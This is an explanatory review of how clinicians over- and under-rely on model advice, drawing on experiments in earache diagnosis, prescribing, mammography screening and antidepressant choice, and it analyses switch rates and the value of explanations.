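# Over-reliance on model recommendations and explanations among clinicians and data scientists

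## What over-reliance means and how it is measured

Over-reliance on a machine-learning model means accepting its output when the output is wrong and the user could have done better without it. Most of the research comes from medicine, where clinicians use clinical decision support, which is software that gives a diagnosis, risk score or treatment suggestion for a patient. Data scientists run a related risk when they use interpretability tools, which display how a model uses its inputs, to check models before anyone depends on them. They sometimes draw conclusions that the displays don't support. In both groups the mistakes are easy to miss, because a model that is usually right improves most people's average results while still misleading them on particular cases.

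In an experiment on earache in Swedish primary care, doctors and medical students often abandoned correct diagnoses after seeing wrong advice that they were told came from an AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) describes how 259 physicians and medical students looked at photographs of eardrums, each with the same short case of a one-and-a-half-year-old with a cold and three days of earache. Participants had 30 seconds to choose between a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum and an acute infection. After 21 photographs, they went through the same set again in a new order, this time with what looked like an AI's probability for each diagnosis. One of the researchers had invented the probabilities so that the highest was on the right diagnosis for 18 images and on a wrong one for three. Participants had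 correctly diagnosed those three images on their own 322 times, and in 174 of those cases they changed to a wrong answer after seeing the probabilities. Accuracy on the three images fell from 56% to 36% among physicians with at least eleven years of experience and from 35% to 17% among medical students, while participants' average confidence on these images did not change.

Each of those 174 answers is a case of over-reliance. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which a user who is wrong rejects or ignores a model's correct output. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, which is hard for a user who does not know whether the model is right. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information or one's own checking, and it produces two kinds of error. A commission error comes from following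 wrong advice, as in the switched earache diagnosis. An omission error occurs when a user misses a problem because the system failed to flag it. For example, a doctor who counts on prescribing software to warn of drug interactions signs a dangerous prescription because no warning appeared.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Hedman and colleagues, following an existing scheme, call a switch from a wrong answer to a right one "beneficial over-reliance", which is appropriate reliance under the definitions above.

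### From cockpits to clinics

The vocabulary of over-reliance comes largely from aviation, where autopilots and flight computers had turned much of a crew's work into monitoring. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), gives the 2009 Turkish Airlines crash as an example, attributing it to over-reliance on a faulty radio altimeter.

In 1997 two human-factors researchers, Parasuraman and Riley, separated misuse of automation from disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, and it leads people to stop monitoring properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, and they traced it commonly to false alarms, which designers invite when they ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose it occurs once in a thousand cases, and an alarm catches every instance but also sounds in 5% of the safe ones. Staff then hear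 about fifty false alarms for each real one, and it is hard to blame them for tuning out. (Parasuraman and Riley also wrote of abuse, meaning that designers and managers automate a task without regard for what this does to the people left working alongside it.)

Two years later Skitka and colleagues, whose work Goddard describes, had students do simulated flight tasks with an unreliable automated aid. In some tasks, these students made more errors than students without an aid. They often followed the aid when other information contradicted it, although they knew it was not fully reliable. The distinction between commission and omission errors comes from this research.

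Goddard then examined how much of this carried over to medicine in a systematic review, which also appeared as a journal article in 2012. The review kept 74 studies from 13,821 papers, including 30 in healthcare and 26 in aviation. Hardly any of the clinical studies set out to measure automation bias. Most of the evidence for it was a by-product of experiments meant to show that the software worked, and few of these experiments reported how often the software was right.

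### The basic experiment

To measure over-reliance, a researcher needs cases with known answers, a record of how people do on them without advice, and then advice that is right on some cases and wrong on others. The researcher usually has to plant the wrong advice. Goddard considered observing real prescribing systems but decided against it, partly because nobody knew how often those systems erred, and therefore how many doctors a study would have to observe to see enough errors.

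Goddard's own experiment used a simulator instead. Twenty-six British general practitioners each prescribed for 20 invented patients, saw the software's advice, and could then change their prescriptions. The advice was right 70% of the time, and the cases with wrong advice were chosen at random. The sample is a weakness because a mailing to 3,005 doctors brought 23 to the study's website, and the rest came through personal contacts.

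Other researchers compare separate groups or conditions. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students prescribe with correct decision support, with incorrect support and with none. This design avoids a problem with before-and-after studies, where committing to an answer first may itself change how people treat the advice. But without a first answer from the same person on the same case, researchers cannot tell who changed their answer after seeing the advice.

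A second problem with before-and-after studies is that people do not always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. In the earache experiment, participants abandoned 284 of 3,132 right answers (9%) on images where the AI display favoured the right diagnosis. Some of the 174 harmful switches must also be noise. The share is probably above 9%, since the three images with wrong advice were harder even before participants saw the advice, with 41% of answers right against 67% for the rest. The study had no group that saw the images twice without advice, so it cannot show how much of the switching was noise. Still, a loss of 54% is far more than noise could plausibly explain.

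Many studies of clinical AI cannot measure over-reliance because they report only one overall accuracy figure. The 2026 scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found thirteen studies that separated results by whether the advice was right. In these studies, wrong advice often lowered diagnostic performance, though experts and more self-confident participants were less likely to follow it.

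### Why agreement is not enough

Counting how often users agree with the model when it is wrong overstates the harm from over-reliance, because people make many of the same mistakes unaided.

Goddard's review pooled four experiments in which some participants had erroneous computer output and others had none. Three tested reading electrocardiograms and one tested checking medication orders. Participants made 231 wrong decisions out of 427 (54%) with the erroneous output and 172 out of 407 (42%) without it. The erroneous output raised the relative risk of a wrong decision by 26% (confidence interval 11% to 44%), which is a real effect but much smaller than the raw 54% suggests. The medication experiment fits awkwardly with the others because it compared nurses checking computer-generated and handwritten infusion orders, which is not quite the same as taking advice.

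The same gap appears within a single experiment in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-two endoscopists judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can turn into cancer, with and without AI. In 99 decisions, both the AI and the endoscopist using it were wrong. The endoscopist had also been wrong without AI in 79 of these, so only 20 were changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

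### Counting the switches

What matters, then, is who changed their answer and in which direction. An invented example makes the arithmetic plain. Take 100 yes-or-no cases. The model is right on 80 and the user, alone, on 70. If their mistakes are unrelated, the cases divide like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User right alone | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| User wrong alone | 24 | 6 | 30 |
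| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Advice can rescue the user on 24 cases and do damage on 14. On the other 62 the two already agree, and on six of those they are wrong together. Now suppose the user sees the advice and switches from wrong to right on 18 of the 24, and from right to wrong on 10 of the 14. The number of right answers afterwards is the old number plus the wrong-to-right switches minus the right-to-wrong ones:

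70 + 18 − 10 = 78

Accuracy rose by eight points, but in the 14 cases where the user was initially right and the model was wrong, the user gave up the correct answer 10 times, an over-reliance rate of 71%. If a study reported only the gain in accuracy, the software would look like a success.

A second user might switch from wrong to right on only 9 of the 24 and from right to wrong on 1 of the 14, which also gives a score of 78. This user rarely over-relies but ignores most of the model's correct advice. The two users therefore have the same accuracy but opposite problems, which would need opposite remedies. Someone who followed the model blindly would over-rely at every opportunity and still score 80, higher than either of them. Perfectly appropriate reliance would give 94.

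Three of the experiments above report enough data to do the same calculations for real people. The figures for Goddard are estimates because they assume that doctors were right on their own equally often, whether they were about to get good or bad advice. That assumption is reasonable because the advice was assigned at random.

| Study | Wrong alone, advice right: switched to right | Right alone, advice wrong: switched to wrong | Accuracy before and after |
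|---|---|---|---|
| Hedman and colleagues | 784 of 1,530 (51%) | 174 of 322 (54%) | 64% to 75% |
| Goddard | 68 of about 180 (38%) | 27 of about 79 (34%) | 50% to 58% |
| Roser and colleagues | 86 of 240 (36%) | 20 of 70 (29%) | 69% to 74% |

Accuracy rose in every study. More troublingly, when the advice contradicted participants, they followed it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, as the first two columns of percentages in each row show. They gained overall because the advice was right far more often than wrong, and there is little sign that they could tell good advice from bad. Goddard reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Of the 95 switches that changed whether a prescription was correct, 72% were improvements, about what we would expect from advice that is right 70% of the time.

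The true figure for helpful switches in the earache row may be higher than 51%, because the published data are inconsistent. Hedman and colleagues report 75% correct after advice, but their counts add up to about 70%, and the shortfall is in the images where the AI was right.

The endoscopists' main problem was under-reliance. They kept a wrong answer 154 times when the AI was correct, and switched from a right answer to a wrong one 20 times when the AI was incorrect. Their final score was 74%, while the AI alone would have scored 85%. In interviews afterwards, they often could not explain why they had disregarded the AI, except to say that it "did not feel right".

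The choice of denominator changes how serious over-reliance appears. The 174 harmful switches in the earache study are 3% of all answers, 22% of answers given after wrong advice, and 54% of the cases in which a participant received wrong advice after first answering correctly. Only the last figure measures how people behave when over-reliance is possible, though the 3% is closer to what a clinic would notice with a system of that accuracy. Goddard's review found right-to-wrong switches in 6% to 11% of all cases across four studies, so the rate among cases where the participant was initially right was higher. The abstract by Roser and colleagues mistakenly gives 9% as the share of initially correct diagnoses that endoscopists changed to incorrect ones. In their table, that 9% is 11 of 122 changes of mind, all made against correct AI output; the share of initially correct diagnoses lost for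 any reason was 31 of 710, or about 4%. Researchers have since built more refined measures of reliance from these counts.

### What explanations are supposed to add

A doctor who sees only a recommended drug and dose can judge the advice only from prior knowledge. If the software also showed the basis for its advice, the doctor might notice when that basis was poor.

Designers have tried several kinds of explanation. A feature-based explanation lists the inputs that counted most towards a prediction, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. The SHAP and GAM plots that data scientists use also describe a model through its inputs. An image overlay, or saliency map, colours the parts of a scan said to have driven the prediction. An example-based explanation shows similar past cases and how they turned out. Written reasoning, which a language model can produce, gives the argument for an answer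 in sentences.

Explanations are meant to help users catch a model's errors. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia because of a label in the corner of an X-ray. An overlay showing what influenced the model would highlight the label instead of the lung, and the radiologist would reject the diagnosis. A sound explanation might also persuade a doubtful clinician to accept good advice. Clinicians would then switch to the model's answer more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. This can work only if the explanation looks different when the model is wrong and the user has the time and knowledge to notice.

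When Goddard's review appeared, the evidence for explanations was limited but encouraging. In a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, people who knew how an aid produced its output relied on it more appropriately. Providing explanations has since become close to standard advice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) names explainable AI and mandatory human oversight as the most commonly proposed safeguards. Roser and colleagues, who found that endoscopists ignored correct output, also recommend explainable AI as a remedy, although their experiment did not test it.

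## Mammography: radiologists reading with a computer's suggestion

Radiologists have used computer advice in breast screening for more than 25 years, and the first systems gave hardly any explanation beyond a mark on the image. The reader of a screening mammogram, usually a radiologist, decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom readers recall, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom they do not. Nearly all the women screened are healthy. In many programmes two people read every image independently, because one reader misses too many cancers.

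### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, scans a mammogram and marks possible tumours and clusters of calcium deposits. Radiologists were supposed to read the image first and then check the marks. American regulators approved the technology in 1998, and its use with digital screening mammograms in the United States rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*.

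*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) followed up a British trial in which 50 readers did about equally well with and without CAD. The software had missed only about 16 cancers in that trial, too few to show what readers do when it fails. So the researchers assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers. The software had marked ten of the cancers correctly, put marks only in the wrong place on eleven, and left nine unmarked. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the cases with the marks visible. They knew the tool as sensitive, and nobody told them it had missed two-thirds of the cancers in this set.

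These readers recalled only 52% of the cancers. The researchers had 19 other people read the same images without CAD to find out whether the cases were simply very hard.

| Cancers | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked (9) | 21% | 46% |

Experienced readers who reviewed the cancers afterwards thought some were impossible to see. With six of those removed, readers still recalled only 33% of the unmarked cancers when using CAD, compared with 54% without it.

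A weakness of the comparison is that the researchers added the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random. The readers without CAD did somewhat better even on correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped the other group, and they recalled slightly more healthy women. Part of the difference may therefore be that they were readier to recall anyone. But that would not easily explain why the gap was 25 points on unmarked cancers and nine on correctly marked ones.

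These are omission errors. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched unmarked images less carefully, or may have noticed something and taken the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless. Taking a missing mark as reassurance was reasonable given the earlier trial, in which each set of 60 cases had six to eleven unmarked normal images and one or two unmarked cancers. The new set had 18 unmarked normal images and nine unmarked cancers, so readers who relied on a missing mark were using a much weaker clue without knowing it.

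In American clinics, the more visible problem was false alarms. Seven mammography facilities in three states adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002. Their radiologists recalled 13.2% of women afterwards, up from 10.1%, and the number of biopsies rose by 20%. The cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per thousand mammograms. However, only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with CAD, so the data could not rule out a worthwhile gain in sensitivity. Diagnostic Imaging reported that most radiologists disputed the findings when they came out in 2007, but that prominent critics of the study agreed that misuse of the software was a concern.

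Lehman, Wellman and Buist (2015) made a much larger comparison in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, using 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity and specificity did not differ, according to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*. Radiologists using CAD found more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts, but no more invasive cancer. CAD did better in one randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, which concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers.

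None of these population figures measures over-reliance. Although the average effect in the British trial was flat, a later analysis described by AuntMinnieEurope found both helpful and harmful effects, depending on the reader's sensitivity and the difficulty of the case.

### An invented AI with twelve wrong suggestions

Newer systems can suggest a conclusion as well as a location. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suggestive of cancer), with a separate category for cases that need more imaging. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves, but the radiologists believed they came from a new AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, so that the radiologists could come to trust the system, and wrong for 12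 of the next 40.

| Readers | Average experience with mammography | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced readers scored 79.7% on mammograms for which the suggestion was right and 19.8% on those for which it was wrong, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). People often describe such results as a fall in accuracy, but the two scores come from different mammograms, and the higher one doesn't show how the readers did on their own. Nobody in the experiment read without the supposed AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What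 a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

The 60-point gap therefore combines the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones. If inexperienced readers would have scored 50% on both kinds of case without suggestions, each effect would be about 30 points. If the 12 cases with wrong suggestions were harder than the others, the harm would be smaller. We cannot work out how many correct judgements the readers abandoned, which was the measure of over-reliance in the earache experiment.

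Even so, the suggestions must have had a large influence. Doctors with five months of mammography experience did about as well as colleagues with more than ten years when the suggestions were right, but the two groups were 26 points apart when the suggestions were wrong. A difference in skill should have shown up in both cases, unless the less experienced doctors were getting many of their right answers from the suggestions.

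A reader who copied every suggestion in the 40-case set would have rated 28 cases correctly, or 70%. If the percentages in the table hold for that set, the inexperienced readers got roughly 62% right, which is worse than copying, and the very experienced readers got roughly 71% right, which is barely better.

Diagnostic Imaging reported that the inexperienced readers gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own BI-RADS skills a two. The AI's suggestions were right for 38 of the 50 mammograms. These readers were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high on the BI-RADS scale, which in a clinic would lead to unnecessary tests. Experience gave some protection, as it has in other tasks, but the study included only five very experienced radiologists, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

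It is unclear how far this carries over to screening. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that 12 errors in 40 is far above the rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The scoring was also stricter than screening requires. A reader who chose category 2 (a benign finding) for a normal mammogram would be marked wrong, even though neither category calls for further tests. Moving from category 3 to 4, however, can lead to a biopsy.

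### Two experiments with unaided readings

Two reader studies from 2026 provide the missing comparison. The first, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, used real mistakes made by a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers judged 60 cases without the AI, then again with it six weeks later. The researchers chose the cases so that the tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

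The AI's wrong marks on healthy breasts had no such effect. Readers correctly cleared more of these women when they used the AI (specificity rose from 21% to 39%), perhaps because many prompts had a low suspicion score. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the AI, but only two did when it displayed three prompts, the highest with a score of 35%.

This result is close to what Alberdi and colleagues saw 22 years earlier, but the newer study had a better design because the same people read the same images with and without AI. However, everyone read without AI first. If readers had become more reluctant to recall patients by the second round for some other reason, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity risen anyway. Eye-tracking data modestly support the idea that the AI changed how readers searched. On the cancers the AI had missed, they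 made 0.44 fixations per second with it and 0.47 without it.

The second experiment is closer to Dratsch's. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps (a form of saliency map). The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the readers. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, readers followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it before deciding, and moved towards it in 61 of 180 (34%) when they saw it after their own first reading.

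With heatmaps, those numbers fell to 32 and 31. The heatmaps may not have caused the drop, since they always came in the last phase, when the radiologists were seeing the images for the third time. The researchers had also altered the recommendations, while the heatmaps presumably still showed what lay behind the model's original answer. A radiologist could then have caught a planted error because the heatmap didn't fit the advice, whereas a model that is really mistaken may produce a heatmap that fits its mistake. Dratsch's invented system had a heatmap too, and readers still followed its wrong suggestions.

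### What happened in screening programmes

If radiologists miss cancers whenever the AI does, AI-supported screening should leave more cancers to be found later. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested this by randomising 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped radiologists locate suspicious areas.

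Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

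The trial mainly tested whether AI would increase interval cancers by more than 20%. It did not. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. That range includes no difference, so the data do not establish the 12% cut in AusDoc's headline. Sánchez adds that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. It also covered only one country's programme and one AI system. Still, omission errors should have increased interval cancers, and on that measure AI-supported screening did at least about as well as two radiologists, with far less work.

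Other screening programmes, which organise reading differently, have reported finding more cancers with AI support. In Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, the AI-STREAM study found 5.70 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.01 without. Germany's PRAIM study, which followed 463,094 women in routine screening, found 6.7 per thousand with AI and 5.7 without, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. PRAIM was not a randomised trial, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain some of its result.

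In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, radiologists could not defer to the AI in the first reading because they did not see its results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that cases above a set risk score went to a consensus conference even if no radiologist had flagged them. Among 58,344 mammograms, one radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates a combined result for MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM but advises against using it because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

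### How both results can be true

Much of the difference between MASAI and the Nottingham test set comes from how often radiologists see a cancer that the software didn't flag. In MASAI's AI group, about eight women in every thousand had a cancer found at screening or afterwards. If software fails to flag one cancer in ten, a radiologist would see an unflagged cancer in about one of every 1,250 women. In the Nottingham test set, nearly one case in four was an unflagged cancer.

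Suppose that AI always lowers readers' sensitivity by 32 points on the cancers it misses, as in Nottingham. The table shows how much it must raise their sensitivity on the cancers it flags to keep overall sensitivity the same.

| Share of cancers the AI misses | Overall loss of sensitivity | Gain needed on flagged cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 20% | 6.4 points | 8.0 points |
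| 35% (the Nottingham test set) | 11.2 points | 17.2 points |

When a system is accurate, a fairly small benefit on most cancers makes up for severe harm on a few. The same trade-off partly explains why CAD helped so little. Most of its marks were false (about two per case in one early system), so radiologists could easily dismiss a correct mark along with the rest.

The 32 points might not stay constant, though. When the software rarely errs, readers have fewer chances to go wrong but also less reason to check it. Alberdi's readers had learned to trust the software before it began to fail. *The message matters*, a paper on searches where cancers are rare, cites earlier experiments in which people missed more cancers when a computer prompt failed than when they had no prompt.

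Workflow also protects against some errors more than others. A consensus conference can keep a false alarm from leading to a recall. A second reader can catch what the first one missed, particularly if neither has seen the AI's output. But MASAI kept the second reader for exams with the highest risk scores, which the AI had already flagged. A cancer with a low score was seen by one radiologist, who had the AI's support. In theory, this arrangement is the most exposed to omission errors, so the low rate of interval cancers is more reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) reported that when Dratsch's results came out, Pascal Baltzer of the Medical University of Vienna suggested running AI in the background as a triage system. MASAI combined triage with visible advice, so we cannot tell from its results how much of the benefit came from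 each.

The results also don't show that the radiologists used the advice well. Some may have missed cancers that the AI scored low and that they would have caught alone, while the AI's help with other cancers more than made up for those misses.

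## Antidepressant choice: clinicians given correct and incorrect recommendations

Nobody can say for certain which antidepressant would have suited a patient best, whereas a missed breast cancer is usually discovered eventually. Guidelines list many drugs as acceptable first choices, so prescribers work largely by trial and error. About a third of patients have not fully recovered after trying up to four drugs. Several research groups have built models that use a patient's characteristics or medical records to predict which treatment will work.

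Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested whether such recommendations would improve prescribers' choices. In this vignette study, participants made decisions about written cases. All 220 participants prescribed antidepressants in the United States, and 195 worked in psychiatry. They typically had about ten years' experience.

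### Five patients, seventeen scenarios

Each participant chose a drug in 17 online scenarios. Five came without advice. The other 12 each came with a recommendation that participants believed a machine-learning model had made, though the researchers had written it. Eight recommendations were correct and four incorrect. The researchers labelled each one as coming from a different model, so that participants would not form a view of how accurate "the model" was.

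Five academic specialists in psychiatric drugs rated 24 antidepressants for each of five invented patients as a worst (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. A drug's score was the rating that most of the specialists gave it. A correct recommendation was the highest-scoring drug for that patient, and an incorrect one was the lowest-scoring.

One of the invented patients had a history of hypertensive heart disease and had already tried a common type of antidepressant without success. In the incorrect version of this case, the first recommendation was venlafaxine, which can raise blood pressure and is less suitable for such a patient according to guidelines. The four other drugs listed below it were all reasonable, and a clinician who missed the heart disease would have seen nothing odd about the advice. The screen also gave a predicted chance that the patient would stay on the drug for at least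 three months, which was always between 70% and 80% for the top drug.

Some recommendations came with a feature-based explanation listing four items from the patient's history. Others came with prescribing rules that two specialists wrote, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. Others came with a placebo explanation, which stated only that the recommendations were based on the patient's diagnosis codes, and some had no explanation.

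### No overall improvement

Without advice, clinicians scored an average of 0.357. The table shows their scores with advice.

| Explanation | Correct recommendation | Incorrect recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All versions together | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Two-thirds of the recommendations were correct, so the average score with advice was:

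(2/3 × 0.384) + (1/3 × 0.299) = 0.356

That is nearly the same as clinicians scored alone. The simulated model would have scored 0.667 by itself, because it gave a best choice two times in three and a worst choice otherwise.

Incorrect advice lowered the average score by a statistically significant 0.058, equivalent to about one choice in 17 moving from best to worst. As in the earache experiment, participants' confidence hardly changed. They rated incorrect recommendations as slightly less helpful than correct ones (3.40 against 3.52 on a five-point scale), so they had some sense that something was wrong.

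The lack of any overall change depends on how often the researchers chose to make the model wrong. If correct advice adds 0.027 and incorrect advice subtracts 0.058, the model has to be right about 68% of the time for the two effects to cancel out, and this one was right 67% of the time. With a model that was right 90% of the time, the same reactions would have raised the average to about 0.375, still a very small gain from a model so much better than its users.

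### Good advice that clinicians did not take

The gain of 0.027 from correct advice was not statistically significant. Clinicians scored 0.384 in those scenarios, and would have scored 1 if they had always taken the correct recommendation. Under-reliance lowered their scores far more than wrong advice did, although the experiment is usually cited as a warning about over-reliance.

We can roughly estimate how often clinicians dropped their own choice for the model's by assuming that they did so in a fixed share of cases. The scores with correct advice imply a share of about 4%, and the scores with incorrect advice imply about 16%. Both shares are low, and sampling error could explain much of the difference between them. We cannot check these estimates against actual switches, because Jacobs and colleagues report average scores and not how often individual clinicians changed their minds.

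Clinicians seem to have ignored the rest of the list too. All five drugs on it were reasonable when the top recommendation was correct, so any choice from the list should have scored at least 0.5.

Some of this resistance may come from the study's design. With five patients and 17 scenarios, each clinician saw the same patient three or four times under different names, and anyone who noticed could have repeated an earlier answer. Participants also had no reason to trust a dozen unfamiliar models. In a clinic they would know a model's track record, which could make them more willing to follow good advice and less watchful for bad advice.

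"Accuracy" here means agreement with five specialists, all from the northeastern United States. The decision has no proven right answer, so a low score from experienced psychiatrists may partly reflect differences of opinion. A clinician who rejected a "correct" drug was not necessarily making a mistake that would have hurt a patient. The general pattern does not depend on the exact scale, though. *Integrating AI Recommendations into the Pharmacologic Management of Major Depressive Disorder* (Jacobs, Perlis and colleagues, 2019), an early report on the same participants, used a scale from 0 to 3. Clinicians averaged 1.69 alone, 1.75 with correct advice and 1.57 with incorrect advice.

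### Did the explanations make things worse?

The lowest score in the experiment, 0.262, came from incorrect advice with a feature-based explanation. This was the only type of explanation with which incorrect advice led to significantly lower scores than no advice. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations did not solve the problem of incorrect recommendations and "can exacerbate issues of overreliance".

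The first half of that conclusion is sound, but showing that the explanation did harm requires comparing incorrect advice with the explanation to incorrect advice without it. Clinicians scored 0.262 with the explanation and 0.298 without it, each with a margin of error of nearly 0.05, and the difference was not significant. Each clinician saw only one scenario that combined incorrect advice with a feature-based explanation, so there were at most 220 answers for that combination. Most of the drop from 0.357 to 0.262 also occurred without any explanation.

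The feature lists plausibly did harm, because a list of items from the patient's own record can make a recommendation for any drug look as if it fits the patient. The prescribing rules covered reasons for and against a drug, which might have helped clinicians spot a bad choice. With incorrect advice, the score for the rules was the highest of the four, at 0.327. But the experiment was too small to establish either effect.

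### Who followed the model

Clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who were "extremely familiar" with it. These results show little sign of a general habit of deference, even among the least familiar clinicians, who rejected the top recommendation about two times in three. Some of their agreement must also have been coincidence.

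The 5% figure is strangely low. Picking at random from 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time, and a competent prescriber who never looked at the advice should match it more often than that, because experts rated most of the recommended drugs highly. Clinicians with more familiarity also had lower scores, yet they were more confident and rated the recommendations as more helpful. Some participants may have clicked high ratings throughout without paying much attention. The researchers had recruited them in two days, partly through social media, and paid them with a $20 gift card. Nothing in the published results proves that participants were inattentive, but it would explain all of these findings.

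*Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues, 2023) did not find the same pattern. In this study, 83 psychiatrists and trainees, mostly from one Canadian hospital, rated treatment advice for an invented patient with depression. Half believed the advice came from AI, and the other half believed it came from another psychiatrist. Some of the advice was wrong, such as a recommendation on one visit to lower the dose of a drug that was working. Familiarity with AI made little difference to the ratings. Only 8% of those who answered the question put themselves in the top two categories of familiarity, compared with 44% in the American experiment. This difference is another reason to be cautious about the American self-ratings.

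Maslej and colleagues also found that participants rated correct advice lower when they thought it came from AI, while the supposed source made no clear difference to their ratings of incorrect advice. The study measured opinions, not prescriptions, but if the same bias affects prescribing, it would help explain why correct recommendations helped the American prescribers so little.

*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a survey experiment with 420 American primary care doctors, found that those with previous exposure to AI were more likely to agree that its advice had contributed to their decision. Doctors' reports of AI's influence on them are a poor guide to what they do, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the 34%-to-5% result. In that earlier experiment, the clinicians who knew most about machine learning also called the advice helpful but hardly ever took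 it. In the 2026 survey, doctors considering a prescription also reported relying more on their own examination than those considering a referral.

### What primary care prescribers wanted

Most of the 2021 sample were psychiatrists, but most treatment for depression begins in primary care. In a companion study, *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, Jacobs, He and colleagues showed a prototype to ten primary care prescribers, redesigned it, and then showed the new version to eight, four of whom had seen the first. The prescribers all worked at one academic medical centre and each session lasted 30 minutes, so the findings are suggestions about design rather than measurements of behaviour.

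The prescribers rarely brought up trust unless the researchers asked. Primary care appointments in the US average about 20 minutes, and the prescribers said they would have no time to judge whether to believe each prediction. They expected to decide once whether a tool was any good, based on randomised trials and on whether colleagues used it. Charts showing which features had most influenced a prediction did not help them. One doctor said the features felt "a little random" and could not see how they would change the treatment.

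This casts doubt on the idea that explanations will let doctors catch errors case by case. It also casts doubt on "design friction", a remedy the research team had suggested in 2019, in which users are deliberately slowed down so that they think about the advice.

The prescribers did want more information when a recommendation surprised them. The redesigned prototype listed nortriptyline, an older antidepressant, as a favourable option for one patient, and a doctor said this would prompt them to check again whether the patient had pain or migraines. More often, surprising output confused participants and they abandoned it. Jacobs and colleagues therefore propose letting doctors open an explanation, when they need one, of how and why a recommendation departs from the usual guidelines.

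That would save time, but surprise is an unreliable sign of a bad recommendation. Venlafaxine is a familiar drug, so a busy doctor might accept it for the patient with heart disease without questioning it. A tool can also improve on a doctor's choices only by sometimes recommending something the doctor would not have chosen, so doctors who reject whatever surprises them will also lose much of the good advice.

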